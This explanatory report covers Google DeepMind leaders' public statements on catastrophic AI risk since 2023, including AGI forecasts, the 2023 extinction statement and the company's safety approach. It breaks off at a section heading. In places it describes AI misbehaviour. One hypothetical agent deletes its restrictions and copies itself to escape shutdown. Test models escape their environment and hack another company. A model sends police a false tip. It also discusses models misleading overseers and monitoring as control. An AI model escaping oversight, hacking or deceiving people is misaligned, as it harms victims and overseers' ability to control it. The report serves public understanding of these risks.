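# What Google DeepMind's leaders have said about catastrophic AI risk since 2023, and how the company's conduct compares

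## Who speaks for Google DeepMind, and when do they expect AGI?

Google DeepMind is Google's artificial intelligence division. It makes the Gemini models used in Google's search engine and chatbot app, and its declared goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do everything a human mind can do. Since 2023, the company's leaders have said publicly that such a machine could cause a catastrophe and have asked governments to build institutions to manage it, while continuing to build it themselves. Comparing their words with their conduct requires knowing who speaks for the company, what they mean by AGI, and how soon they expect it. The timing matters because a company should do much more now about a danger it expects in three years than about one it expects in fifty.

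### The company and its leaders

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy, a video game developer and a neuroscientist. He told a Stanford audience that the business plan was to solve intelligence first, then use it to solve everything else (McDowell, 2026). "And people were quite confused," he recalled. "But we really meant it." Google bought the company in January 2014 (Fortune, 2026). Hassabis turned down a bigger offer from Facebook, partly, he told TIME, because Google accepted DeepMind's ethical red lines. DeepMind worked alongside Google Brain, Google's other AI lab, until April 2023, when Google merged the two under Hassabis, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He told TIME later that year that the merger "allows us to go faster".

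Hassabis has made most of the public statements. He was chief executive until 5 August 2026 and is now chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Legg is Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist. He finished his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, in 2008, when few academics would study the subject, and he launched the DeepMind Institute in September 2026. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) described the institute's remit as what comes after AGI, from safety to giving everyone a stake in the growth. Lila Ibrahim, who speaks less often, was chief operating officer at the start of 2023 and chaired the internal ethics board, the Institutional Review Committee. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who started DeepMind's deep learning team and was later its chief technology officer, has run Google DeepMind since August 2026 and reports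 to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet.

Suleyman and Geoffrey Hinton have both said striking things about AI risk, but neither speaks for Google DeepMind. Suleyman now runs Microsoft's AI business (ETV Bharat, *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist*, 2026). Hinton, the neural network pioneer who had worked at Google Brain, left Google in spring 2023 and has spoken for himself since.

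In August 2026, Hassabis handed over daily operations but stayed on as an adviser on models and research. He also kept leading Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Kavukcuoglu became senior vice president, without the title of chief executive, and took charge of Gemini development, frontier research and the Gemini app. *The next chapter of our AI momentum* contains the messages Pichai and Hassabis sent to staff on the day it was published. Hassabis's stated reason was that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted time for the big picture. Pichai wrote that the two had long discussed such a role for Hassabis, and that Hassabis had already been spending much of his time on outside engagement.

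*Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) described less flattering circumstances. Gemini 3.5 Pro, the next flagship model, was months behind its June target. Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer had gone to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hassabis, had gone to Anthropic. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, announced his own departure on the same day. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) quoted a former Google employee predicting that more people would leave, and reported a Google spokesperson's statement that the two moves were not connected. Both accounts can be true, since Hassabis may have wanted to leave daily management at a time when it was also going badly. The date of his remarks matters because since 5 August he has advised the people in charge of Gemini rather than being in charge of it himself.

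### What they mean by AGI

Hassabis uses AGI to mean a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. His test, which he described in an April 2025 interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025), is whether the system could have come up with general relativity from the information Einstein had in the 1900s. The system would also have to think of a conjecture worth proving, not just prove a hard one. In the same interview, he complained that others had watered the term down, some to raise money.

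At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis set an even higher bar for AGI. Marcus (2026) transcribed his answer in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*. Hassabis said an AGI would have to invent a new genre of art, as Picasso did, not just imitate old ones. He said it would also need the physical intelligence of elite athletes, which robotics was still a long way from achieving.

Legg uses a scale of AI capability, which he explained to the mathematician and broadcaster Hannah Fry in December 2025. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* summarised it. The lowest level is minimal AGI, an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Such a system might learn a card game from its rules, follow the plot of a film and do an ordinary office job, but be unable to compose a symphony. Full AGI covers the whole range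 of human cognitive ability, including composing symphonies and developing new scientific theories, and superintelligence goes beyond that. To test whether a system has reached the minimal level, Legg proposed giving it a broad set of ordinary human tasks. If it passed, teams of people would spend months, with full access to its workings, looking for a typical human task it could not do. The system would count as minimal AGI if they found none. Hassabis could consistently say that a system that passed this test was nowhere near AGI.

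A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached, such as the top model of a new Gemini generation. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting damage to civilisation, with human extinction as the extreme case. An engineered pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be one example. The term doesn't cover smaller harms, such as a chatbot libelling somebody.

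Hassabis distinguishes two kinds of danger, misuse and loss of control. Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system for a harmful purpose, such as using a drug design system to design toxins. TIME reported that researchers building such a tool had found it could easily be repurposed to make deadly new chemicals. Loss of control is harm done by a system that pursues aims its developers did not intend and that they cannot stop. For example, an AI agent might delete the restrictions on its own behaviour and then copy itself elsewhere so that nobody could switch it off.

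Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable successors, which then do the same, with little human help. In May 2026 Hassabis said that systems were not yet improving on their own. He called the present stage "soft self-improvement", meaning that coding agents make human engineers much more productive, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO*. He said all the leading laboratories were focused on the stronger version, which would speed up research and also carry risks.

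### The forecasts

Legg's forecast has the longer history. At the end of 2011 he wrote on his blog that he was leaving his prediction for human-level AI unchanged: a log-normal distribution with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028, assuming that nothing crazy such as a nuclear war happened. In other words, 2025 was the single likeliest year, and a long tail of later dates pulled the average out to 2028. In an interview the same year he gave the odds as 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. (Strictly, the halfway point of a log-normal curve falls a little before its mean, but Legg was content with 2028 for both.)

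He repeated the 50% estimate to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2023, adding that he would not be surprised if AGI had still not arrived by then. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the exchange in *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI*. By December 2025 he was applying the estimate specifically to minimal AGI. It is hard to say whether he meant the same thing in 2011, since "human-level" could cover either end of his later scale.

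The most recent forecasts by Hassabis and Legg come from Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), on an interview Hassabis gave to *The Wall Street Journal Magazine*; the broadcaster CNA, citing the *Financial Times* on Legg; and the business magazine Inc. Russia.

| Date | Who | Forecast, with the years it implies | What counts as AGI | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
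| April 2025 | Hassabis | Perhaps five to ten years (2030–2035) | All human cognitive capabilities | Perrigo |
| December 2025 | Hassabis | Five to ten years (2030–2035) | "AGI", no definition reported | Tom's Guide |
| December 2025 | Legg | 50% by 2028, then three to six years more (2031–2034) | Minimal AGI, then full AGI | The Decoder |
| January 2026 | Hassabis | Five to ten years (2031–2036) | All human cognitive capabilities, plus physical intelligence | Marcus |
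| May 2026 | Hassabis | About 2030, possibly 2029 | "AGI", no definition reported | Axios |
| September 2026 | Legg | "Comfortable" with 50% by 2028 | Minimal AGI | CNA |
| October 2026 | Hassabis | Two to three years (2028 or 2029) | "Human-level AI", in the outlet's gloss | Tom's Guide |
| November 2026 | Legg | 65% by 2028 | "AGI", probably minimal AGI | Inc. Russia |

In December 2025, Legg's range for full AGI fell within the range Hassabis was giving for AGI. Their forecasts sounded several years apart almost entirely because Legg's headline forecast used a less demanding standard.

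Since then, Hassabis has moved his forecast much earlier. By October 2026 the latest date in his range was 2029, two years before the earliest date he had given at Davos in January. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry's forecasts, noticed the shift while it was under way. He compared the Davos answer with a remark at Stanford in late May, when Hassabis put AGI at "2030 plus or minus a year", and sided with the slower forecast. Those two forecasts overlap at 2031, so Marcus had found a sharp change of emphasis more than a contradiction.

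Hassabis's own explanation is that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, now plainly work, and that he has grown more confident that the industry is on the right technical path. Those are reasons to expect AGI sooner, but they don't resolve the gaps he had listed a few months earlier. In January he told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training, "has not been cracked yet". He also listed robotics. In April he still named continual learning as a problem, along with memory and unreliable reasoning, according to Tom's Guide. Perhaps he came to think that all of these would be solved by 2029. Or he may be predicting a date for something more modest than AGI as he defines it.

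He has also said that he picks some of his language for effect. In May he told Google's developer conference that humanity stood in the "foothills of the singularity" (the singularity is a supposed point at which technology advances too fast for anyone to predict). He later told Axios that such terms were "a little bit provocative" and that he used them partly to get governments and economists to prepare. Although he was talking about his rhetoric rather than his dates, the admission is a fair reason to read the dates with some care.

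Legg's jump to 65% is notable because his figure had not changed for about fifteen years. In September 2026 he had called it premature to say that anyone had achieved AGI, despite claims by executives at Nvidia and OpenAI. The magazine Inc. Russia reported the new figure alongside a run of scientific results in late November. The most prominent was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, by an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's Claude model. The proof had passed a series of independent technical checks by 27 November, though the institute that offers a $1 million prize for it had not yet recognised it. Such results count differently under the two definitions of AGI. In April 2025 Hassabis had said he was "pretty sure" that AI would soon solve one of the prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, and that doing so would not meet his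 test. The magazine's Russian phrase for Legg's deadline could mean either "by" or "before" 2028, and the second reading would leave barely thirteen months for AGI to arrive.

### What was on record by January 2023

Legg was already worried about AI in the 2011 interview. He named it as his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second, and put the chance of human extinction soon after human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%". He expected the human team behind the first such system to scale it up beyond human level, and thought it would probably start improving itself only after that. He thought awareness of the risk was too low, but he was nervous about raising it. By the time mainstream researchers began to worry, he said, companies or governments might be panicking in secret, which could lead to an arms race.

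Hassabis made his best-known early warning in TIME's *DeepMind's CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He's Urging Caution* (12 January 2023). "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things," he said, reversing an old Facebook motto. He told the magazine that AI was on the cusp of producing tools that could deeply damage human civilisation, and he urged competitors to take more care. He compared some people in the field to experimenters who do not realise they are handling dangerous material. The profile came out at the height of the excitement over ChatGPT, but Perrigo, who conducted the interview, later dated it to November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT's release, which suggests that Hassabis was not reacting to a rival's success.

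According to the same profile, DeepMind was applying that caution to its own work. It was holding back its chatbot, Sparrow, while researchers taught it to cite its sources, and Hassabis spoke of testing it privately some time in 2023. He also suggested that AI companies might soon have to stop publishing their findings openly, because some readers, including nation states, used the published research without contributing any of their own.

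Yet in early 2022 DeepMind had published Chinchilla, a study showing that developers had trained many leading models inefficiently and could get more capability from the same computing power. Hassabis told TIME that the internal ethics board had debated whether publishing it would be unethical, since less scrupulous firms could use the findings to release stronger models without firm guardrails. DeepMind went ahead, partly because "we weren't the only people to know". That may well have been true of Chinchilla, but any laboratory with able rivals could make the same argument, including the ones Hassabis was asking to slow down.

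## What did they endorse by signing the 2023 statement on extinction risk?

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that researches large-scale risks from AI and campaigns to reduce them, published a one-sentence statement. Hassabis, Legg and Ibrahim signed it. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Extinction is a much more severe outcome than the damage to civilisation that Hassabis had warned of in TIME that January. It is less clear how much he committed himself to by signing, because the Center had written the sentence so that people with very different views could agree to it.

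### Why it was so short

Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported that the Center first shared the statement with a few well-known experts, including Hinton. It then reached the big laboratories, where some employees signed. By publication day, more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that he had kept the statement to 22 words to unite people who shared a general concern but disagreed about the particular dangers or the remedies. He said that pushing a menu of 30 possible interventions "dilutes the message".

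The Center for AI Safety also wanted the statement to create common knowledge, as it explained on the signature page, *Statement on AI Risk*. Common knowledge exists when people know something and also know that everyone else knows it. Researchers who worry about extinction may each keep quiet because they assume their colleagues would think them cranks. A public list of names shows them that others share the worry. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such fears only in private.

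That description doesn't fit Google DeepMind's founders very well, though it may fit their employees better. Legg had given odds on human extinction in a 2011 interview, and Hassabis had urged caution in a national magazine.

### Who signed at Google, and who did not

More than 60 of the signers gave DeepMind or Google DeepMind as their employer. Apart from Hassabis, Legg and Ibrahim, a few held senior jobs outside research, including Helen King, a senior director of responsibility, and Vijay Bolina, the chief information security officer. Allan Dafoe led the AGI strategy and governance team. Nearly all the others were research scientists and engineers.

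The researchers who signed included safety specialists, but also many people known for making AI more capable. Among the safety specialists, Rohin Shah and Geoffrey Irving each led a team working on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. Among the others, David Silver was one of the scientists behind AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go, and Ian Goodfellow had co-written the standard textbook on deep learning.

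Several senior people elsewhere in Google also signed, including James Manyika, its senior vice president for research, technology and society; Marian Croak, who ran its centre for responsible AI; Jay Yagnik and Yossi Matias, both vice presidents; and the futurist Ray Kurzweil.

Pichai, Dean and Kavukcuoglu are not among the names the Center displays. Their absence doesn't prove that they disagreed. The text passed from person to person, so perhaps nobody asked them, and Pichai, as chief executive of a listed company, has his own reasons to avoid the word "extinction". Their absence matters more now because Kavukcuoglu has since taken over Gemini from Hassabis.

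Google itself did not sign either. All the signatories were individuals, although the South African technology site htxt reported that "the likes of Google DeepMind and OpenAI" had signed. The Center for AI Safety wrote in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that it had checked the signatories by email or personal contact, and that Meta's leaders had not signed. Those leaders included Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both of whom signed.

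Hassabis, Legg and Ibrahim were still listed as signatories in a January 2026 copy of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, and Ibrahim reaffirmed her position in August 2026.

### What the sentence commits a signer to

The statement does not specify how to mitigate the risk. Supporters of more safety research, licences for large models or a permanent ban on building them could all sign, since any of these might reduce it. The statement also does not specify who should act, which could be governments, companies or some body that did not yet exist.

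The phrase "the risk of extinction from AI" implies that the risk exists but doesn't specify its size. A researcher who puts the chance at one in two and another who puts it at one in a thousand could both sign in good conscience. The second could reason that a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to an expected loss of eight million lives, which would justify a large effort to prevent it.

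The sentence also leaves open how extinction would come about, whether through misuse or loss of control. The Center divided the dangers of AI into eight categories, ranging from AI-designed chemical weapons to people becoming completely dependent on machines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023), but it put none of them in the statement. It also left out any date, so people who expected AGI in 2028 had as much reason to sign as people who expected it in 2100.

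"Should be a global priority" is the most substantive part of the statement, because someone could believe that AI might kill everyone and still reject this part. Signers are saying that people can do something useful about the risk before the technology is better understood, and that the problem belongs to the whole world rather than to a few companies.

The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war is harder to interpret. Roose took it to mean that AI should be considered a risk "on a par with" the other two. On a weaker reading, AI merely belongs on the same list. Governments control nuclear weapons through treaties, inspections and tight restrictions on materials, and they do not let private firms compete to sell them to the public. If AI deserved the same treatment, Google DeepMind would be operating under far heavier state control than anything it faced in 2023. Treating AI like pandemics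 would require much less. As Hendrycks remarked in the press release, pandemics were not on the public's radar before COVID-19. Depending on which example they cited, signers could ask for a great deal or very little.

The statement doesn't oblige its signers to do anything. Google DeepMind could train a more powerful model without contradicting its leaders' signatures, and could even release it in a hurry, as long as someone was treating extinction as a priority. Hassabis would contradict his signature if he dismissed extinction as science fiction or lobbied against every attempt to reduce the risk, but almost any other conduct is compatible with it. The statement is therefore a poor standard for judging the company's later conduct, though it is good evidence of what he was willing to say he believed in May 2023.

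### The texts that asked for more

Two months before the Center's statement, more than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the largest AI models. The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, organised the letter. The signers were worried about "an out-of-control race to develop and deploy ever more powerful digital minds". Elon Musk signed, and the press soon reported that he was backing his own competitor to ChatGPT.

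Few people at the leading laboratories signed the pause letter, as Roose reported, and the Los Angeles Times noted that it lacked the support of executives at the major AI companies. Hassabis, Legg and Ibrahim had therefore not taken the chance to ask for a pause in March, but in May they were willing to call reducing the risk of extinction a global priority. The merger that, by Hassabis's account, allowed them to go faster happened between the two. Unlike the May statement, the pause letter specified what should stop and for how long, so if a laboratory's chief executive had signed it and carried on training, everybody could have seen that he had not meant it.

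The Future of Life Institute tried again in October 2025, with a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Hinton and Bengio also signed this statement, but no leader of Google DeepMind appears to have done so. On Legg's scale, superintelligence comes after full AGI, so the company could in principle have reached its declared goal without breaching such a ban, though it would then have had to stop a short way beyond that goal, at a point set by other people.

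Staff at the AI companies wrote the next appeal themselves, with help from two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) came out in late July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped their test environment and hacked another company. The signers warned that the leading companies believed they were close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They wrote that no company or country wanted to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing the whole field. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signers wanted the ability to slow development but were not asking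 anyone to slow it yet.

The most senior signer of *Pacing the Frontier* from Google DeepMind was Jasjeet Sekhon, its chief strategy officer. According to a later copy, he wrote that people could have the benefits of a coming "intelligence explosion" and still manage the risks, but only if they built the tools before they needed them. By then, the number of signers had grown from 1,171 to 1,386. Anca Dragan, Google's vice president for AI safety and alignment, also signed, as she had the 2023 statement when she was a professor at Berkeley.

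Their colleagues signed for different reasons. Matthew Rahtz, an engineer who had spent three years evaluating what AI models can do, called the recent pace a shock. Neel Nanda, another signer of the 2023 statement, thought a change of pace might prove necessary and would take preparation, so having the option was "obviously good". Danny Sawyer thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he would rather have a plan than panic.

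Hassabis and Legg seem not to have signed the employees' letter. Its organisers listed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, near the top, and would very likely have listed Hassabis prominently too. Neither Hassabis nor Legg appears in the accounts of the prominent signers by The Decoder and by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Hassabis may have felt that a chief executive should not sign an employees' letter, although Amodei evidently disagreed. Hassabis probably didn't object to the idea. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, cited him in her comment as one of the leaders who had publicly supported the ability to slow down. Infobae's *Google pide un marco regulatorio global para prevenir desastres* (2026) reported that in September he backed an essay by Amodei that argued for slowing down.

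Google as a company does not seem to have endorsed the letter, then or since. Anthropic said it supported the letter. OpenAI said the world would at some point need to pace the advance of AI, and that it hoped to contribute to the work. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that Google did not immediately respond to CNN's request for comment. Mowshowitz collected the companies' endorsements the next day and had none from Google.

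Google's staff were also less keen to sign than their rivals' staff, if a count that Mowshowitz reproduced is roughly right. Andrew Trask searched the letter's website for each company's name and divided the number of results by the company's employee count on LinkedIn. He got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google and DeepMind (199 of 10,219). Google employs far more than 10,219 people, so that figure presumably covers Google DeepMind alone, while the 199 includes anyone who gave their employer as Google. The real share at Google DeepMind may well be lower. A low share might only mean that the organisers knew fewer people there.

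In 2023 the signers named the worst possible outcome, extinction, without asking for anything in particular. Their 2026 letter makes a fairly specific request but does not use the word "extinction". It opens by saying that AI could make the future dramatically better but that this is "not guaranteed". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction, had signed the 2023 statement and thought the new letter far too soft. He pointed out that experts were arguing over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation was 2–20% or above 90%, and wrote that a bridge would be closed at once if engineers disagreed about it in that way.

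thezvi replied that harsher wording would have cost a lot of signatures. That is probably right, and it is Hendrycks's old argument for the 22 words. Organisers who want hundreds of people from competing companies can apparently get them to name the danger or to request a remedy, and have to go easy on one of the two.

### The objections of 2023

Some critics thought the warnings were a form of advertising, because saying that a product might end the world implies that it is very powerful. Brian Merchant, a technology columnist at the Los Angeles Times, had made this case in March 2023, before the statement existed. He wrote that for somebody in the position of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, "apocalyptic doomsaying about the terrifying power of AI serves your marketing strategy".

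This is an argument about motive, and AI could be dangerous even if every executive who called it dangerous was trying to sell it. But if Altman or Hassabis would have signed whether or not he believed the statement, his signature is weak evidence of the risk. The signatures of people with nothing to sell are better evidence, and there were many, including philosophers, climate scientists and pandemic specialists. Hinton had given up his job at Google so that he could speak freely. The theory also fits Legg poorly, because he was saying much the same in 2011, when DeepMind was a start-up with no product to advertise.

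Alex Kantrowitz, a technology writer who later interviewed Hassabis about AGI, suspected a political motive. He noted on Twitter that the Center's funding was opaque and speculated that the campaign might be connected with the AI executives' calls for regulation. He recalled that Facebook and other social media companies had once asked for rules and were then consulted when legislators wrote them. The Center did not immediately answer when the Los Angeles Times asked who funded it.

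Kantrowitz's suspicion had some circumstantial support. Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had met President Biden and Vice President Harris that same month to discuss regulation, and Altman had spoken in favour of government licences for the makers of the largest models. A licence would be a small expense for Google but might be a serious obstacle for a new competitor. Still, Kantrowitz was speculating about why people had signed, and the statement proposes no rule that could favour anybody. His suspicion is much more useful when a signer proposes a particular rule, because then one can work out whom it would disadvantage.

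htxt complained that the companies concerned had not said they would stop developing their models. This is a charge of inconsistency, and it leaves open whether the signers did not believe the sentence or believed it and thought that stopping alone would achieve nothing. Neither possibility would make the sentence false.

The doubts that do bear on the statement's truth came from sceptics whom Roose described without naming. They directly denied the risk, at least for the systems of 2023, arguing that AI was still too immature to threaten humanity's existence. They were more concerned about short-term problems such as biased and incorrect answers. The signature list does not refute their denial, because the Center collected names from people who agreed and did not poll the field. The list shows that the worry was respectable, but not how common it was or how likely the danger is. Later events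 are stronger evidence against the sceptics. By July 2026 the AI companies' own staff were responding to a case in which models had broken out of a test and into another firm's systems. That is very far from extinction, but it is a different kind of problem from the biased and incorrect answers that concerned the sceptics.

The second half concerns priorities. If talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI is already causing, perhaps reducing the risk of extinction should not be a global priority, even if the risk is real. Hendrycks answered that societies can deal with both. In the Center for AI Safety press release, he listed malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks that the world was already grappling with, and said that industry and governments also needed to confront the threat to human existence. He is right that the two don't exclude each other,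 and some measures, such as testing models before release, could help with both. But legislators have limited time, and they might not attend to both problems even though they could. Hendrycks and his critics were arguing before anyone could know whether the warnings would crowd out other work, which depended on what governments and journalists did after May 2023.

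## Which dangers do they name, and how likely do they say catastrophe is?

Hassabis names the same two dangers, misuse and loss of control, in nearly every interview. He has spoken about both with growing urgency since 2025, but he and Ibrahim refuse to say how likely a catastrophe is. Legg did give a very wide range in 2011.

### Misuse and loss of control

In late May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs. CNN interviewed Hassabis at a London festival the following week. *Google's DeepMind CEO has two worries when it comes to AI* (Eadicicco and Stewart, 2025) reported that he was more concerned about AI falling into the wrong hands and a lack of guardrails on autonomous systems than about job losses.

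Hassabis said misuse is hard to prevent because good and bad actors want the same technology. He wanted to keep powerful systems away from bad actors, both individuals and rogue states, while letting everyone else do "many, many amazing things" with them. Restricting access is awkward for him because he strongly supports open science. DeepMind gave away the results of AlphaFold, its program for predicting protein structures, and about three million researchers have used them. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in July 2025, he said he had not heard a clear solution to the problem of access (*Transcript for Demis Hassabis*).

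Loss of control worries Hassabis more as systems become more autonomous. A chatbot can give a bad answer, but somebody still has to act on it. An agent carries out the steps itself, so its developers need to know it will stay within its limits when nobody is checking each step. Fridman said he worried more about the humans and asked which danger worried Hassabis more. Hassabis replied that the two operate over different timescales and are equally important. Misuse is the nearer problem, since people can already misuse existing systems, while the risk of losing control grows as systems approach AGI.

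He also thought the two problems were "interlocking". AI could help give early warning of a biological or nuclear plot, for example, but only if that AI was reliable. A company that could not control its own systems would therefore be worse at stopping misuse too.

Hassabis made a more hopeful argument in December 2025, when Mike Allen of Axios interviewed him on stage in San Francisco. According to TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*, an unofficial summary, he argued that business customers will demand guarantees about how AI agents behave, and so will reward responsible suppliers. That seems right for failures that customers can see, such as an agent deleting a company's files. The argument is much less convincing for a catastrophe, because most victims would not be customers and the supplier would have no chance to win back lost business.

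### How the company's researchers divide the risks

Google DeepMind's researchers had given a fuller account that April in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). The paper explains how the company might build AGI without causing severe harm, meaning "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". Its 30 authors include Legg, Dafoe and Dragan.

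The definition of severe harm is deliberately loose. Extinction clearly counts, but in a passage quoted by Fortune (2025), the researchers leave less clear cases to society, "guided by its collective risk tolerance and conceptualisation of harm", because they say Google DeepMind should not decide them. Fortune also noted that they did not specifically explain how AGI might cause extinction. The researchers treat severe harms separately because nobody can safely wait for one to happen before deciding what to do about it. Developers must therefore prepare before they have clear evidence that a system can cause the harm, which Shah and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma".

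They sort the sources of harm into four areas, mainly by who is at fault. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to look for weaknesses in a dummy computer network, and the agent breaks into a real hospital's network instead.

- It is **misuse** if the user told the agent to attack the hospital, against the developer's wishes.
- It is **misalignment** if the agent knew that its developer did not intend it to break into the hospital, and did so anyway.
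- It is a **mistake** if the agent took the hospital's computers for part of the dummy network.
- It is a **structural risk** if agents from several companies each probed the hospital a little and together brought its network down, so that fixing any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

Hassabis's two dangers correspond roughly to misuse and misalignment, although misalignment is broader than loss of control. It also includes cases where a model gives its human overseers a persuasive answer while knowing that the answer is wrong. Shah and colleagues use "knowing" very loosely, so that it applies to a model that has merely picked up an instinctive bias in training as well as to one that schemes.

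They concentrate on misuse and misalignment and set aside mistakes and structural risks. They expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to deal with mistakes, and they consider severe harm from mistakes "significantly less likely" than from misuse or misalignment. Structural risks are harder for a developer to fix because they often require new norms or institutions. A race that leads all companies to cut corners would be a structural risk, so the company's technical plan largely leaves out the danger behind many of Hassabis's appeals to governments.

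The plan also covers only systems that match or exceed the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and it leaves the new dangers of superintelligence for later research. Shah and colleagues nevertheless see nothing that would stop AI at the human level. They find it plausible that powerful systems will exist by 2030, and that AI will then speed up its own development in a runaway feedback loop. They also assume that capabilities will not jump suddenly for a given increase in computing power and research effort, which gives developers a chance to test their defences on weaker systems first. But if computing power and research effort grow quickly, developers might have very little time for those tests.

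To prevent misuse, the researchers propose checking whether a model has a dangerous capability and, if it does, blocking access to it. A developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, watch for suspicious users, restrict some functions to vetted users, and protect the model from theft. Specialist testers then try to break through these safeguards. To guard against misalignment, the researchers propose that the developer first try to train a model that does what people intend, using AI to help supervise systems that humans can't supervise alone. In case that fails, the developer also treats the finished model as an untrusted insider, limiting what it can do and monitoring what it does.

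### From theory to "early warning shots"

In 2025 Hassabis still said that the AI systems of the time posed no existential risk, but by December he thought some serious dangers were close. In the interview with Allen he picked out cyberattacks on energy and water systems, which he called "the most obvious vulnerable vector". Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025) quoted him as saying that such attacks were "probably almost already happening now", though perhaps not yet with very sophisticated AI. He does not seem to have had a particular attack in mind. He gave the threat as one reason Google focuses heavily on cybersecurity.

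Axios put these attacks under the heading "catastrophic outcomes". Most attacks on a water company would fall far short of mass death or lasting damage to civilisation. A long failure of a national power grid might come close to that scale, because hospitals, food supplies and water pumps depend on electricity.

His language became broader in May 2026, when he described AI agents to Axios as a "practice run" for AGI. That week he also spoke at Stanford's business school. The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at “species-level transition”* (2026) reported that he saw "little margin for error" over the next decade. He disagreed with people in the industry who called the risks overblown, and warned that frontier models could be used to design pathogens or launch cyberattacks. He also asked supporters of open-source AI how they planned to deal with bad actors.

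The university's own transcript, which McDowell published in June, does not include "species-level transition", "little margin for error", or the remarks on pathogens and open-source AI, so the university probably cut part of the talk. The remaining text is somewhat calmer. Hassabis said the public was "right to be concerned" and that he was too, but he called himself a cautious optimist and thought humanity had always worked things out "when the chips are down". He complained that some of his peers were "way too certain" in their pronouncements when there was "huge uncertainty", which he found worrying in itself.

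Before Hassabis spoke in Dublin on 14 October 2026, AI agents had broken into corporate networks, and Anthropic had just disclosed that one of its models had sent the police a false tip about a homicide. The Indian Express' *Google Deepmind’s Hassabis calls AI hacks ‘early warning shots’* reported him saying that the hacks had not been major because the systems "aren't that powerful yet". He said hacks could become major "looking into next year and the next couple years" if companies and governments did not do more to secure the systems. He wanted the industry to learn from biology and the nuclear sector, which have established practices for protecting critical systems. According to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026), he spoke at Ireland's International AI Summit, where Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called 2026 a "sobering" year and pushed for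 new laws.

His opinion of existing systems changed surprisingly little over this period. In December 2025 he said the attackers' AI was perhaps not very sophisticated yet, and in October 2026 he said the agents were not that powerful yet. The bigger change was that he expected serious trouble sooner. In mid-2025 he mostly spoke of loss of control as something that would grow as AGI approached, but in Dublin he warned about the following year. This is consistent with his forecast for AGI, which he had also brought forward.

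The attackers were also different. In December, Hassabis imagined people using AI tools to attack power stations. In the incidents he discussed in Dublin, AI agents had done the hacking themselves, so a danger he once placed further off had occurred in a mild form. A "major" hacking incident could do enormous damage without coming close to causing extinction, and Hassabis did not claim that extinction was possible by 2028.

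Calling the hacks warning shots also depends on Shah and colleagues' assumption that progress will be gradual. A small incident is a useful warning if the next one is only somewhat worse and people have time to act in between. If AI starts to accelerate its own development, they could have very little time.

### The probabilities on record

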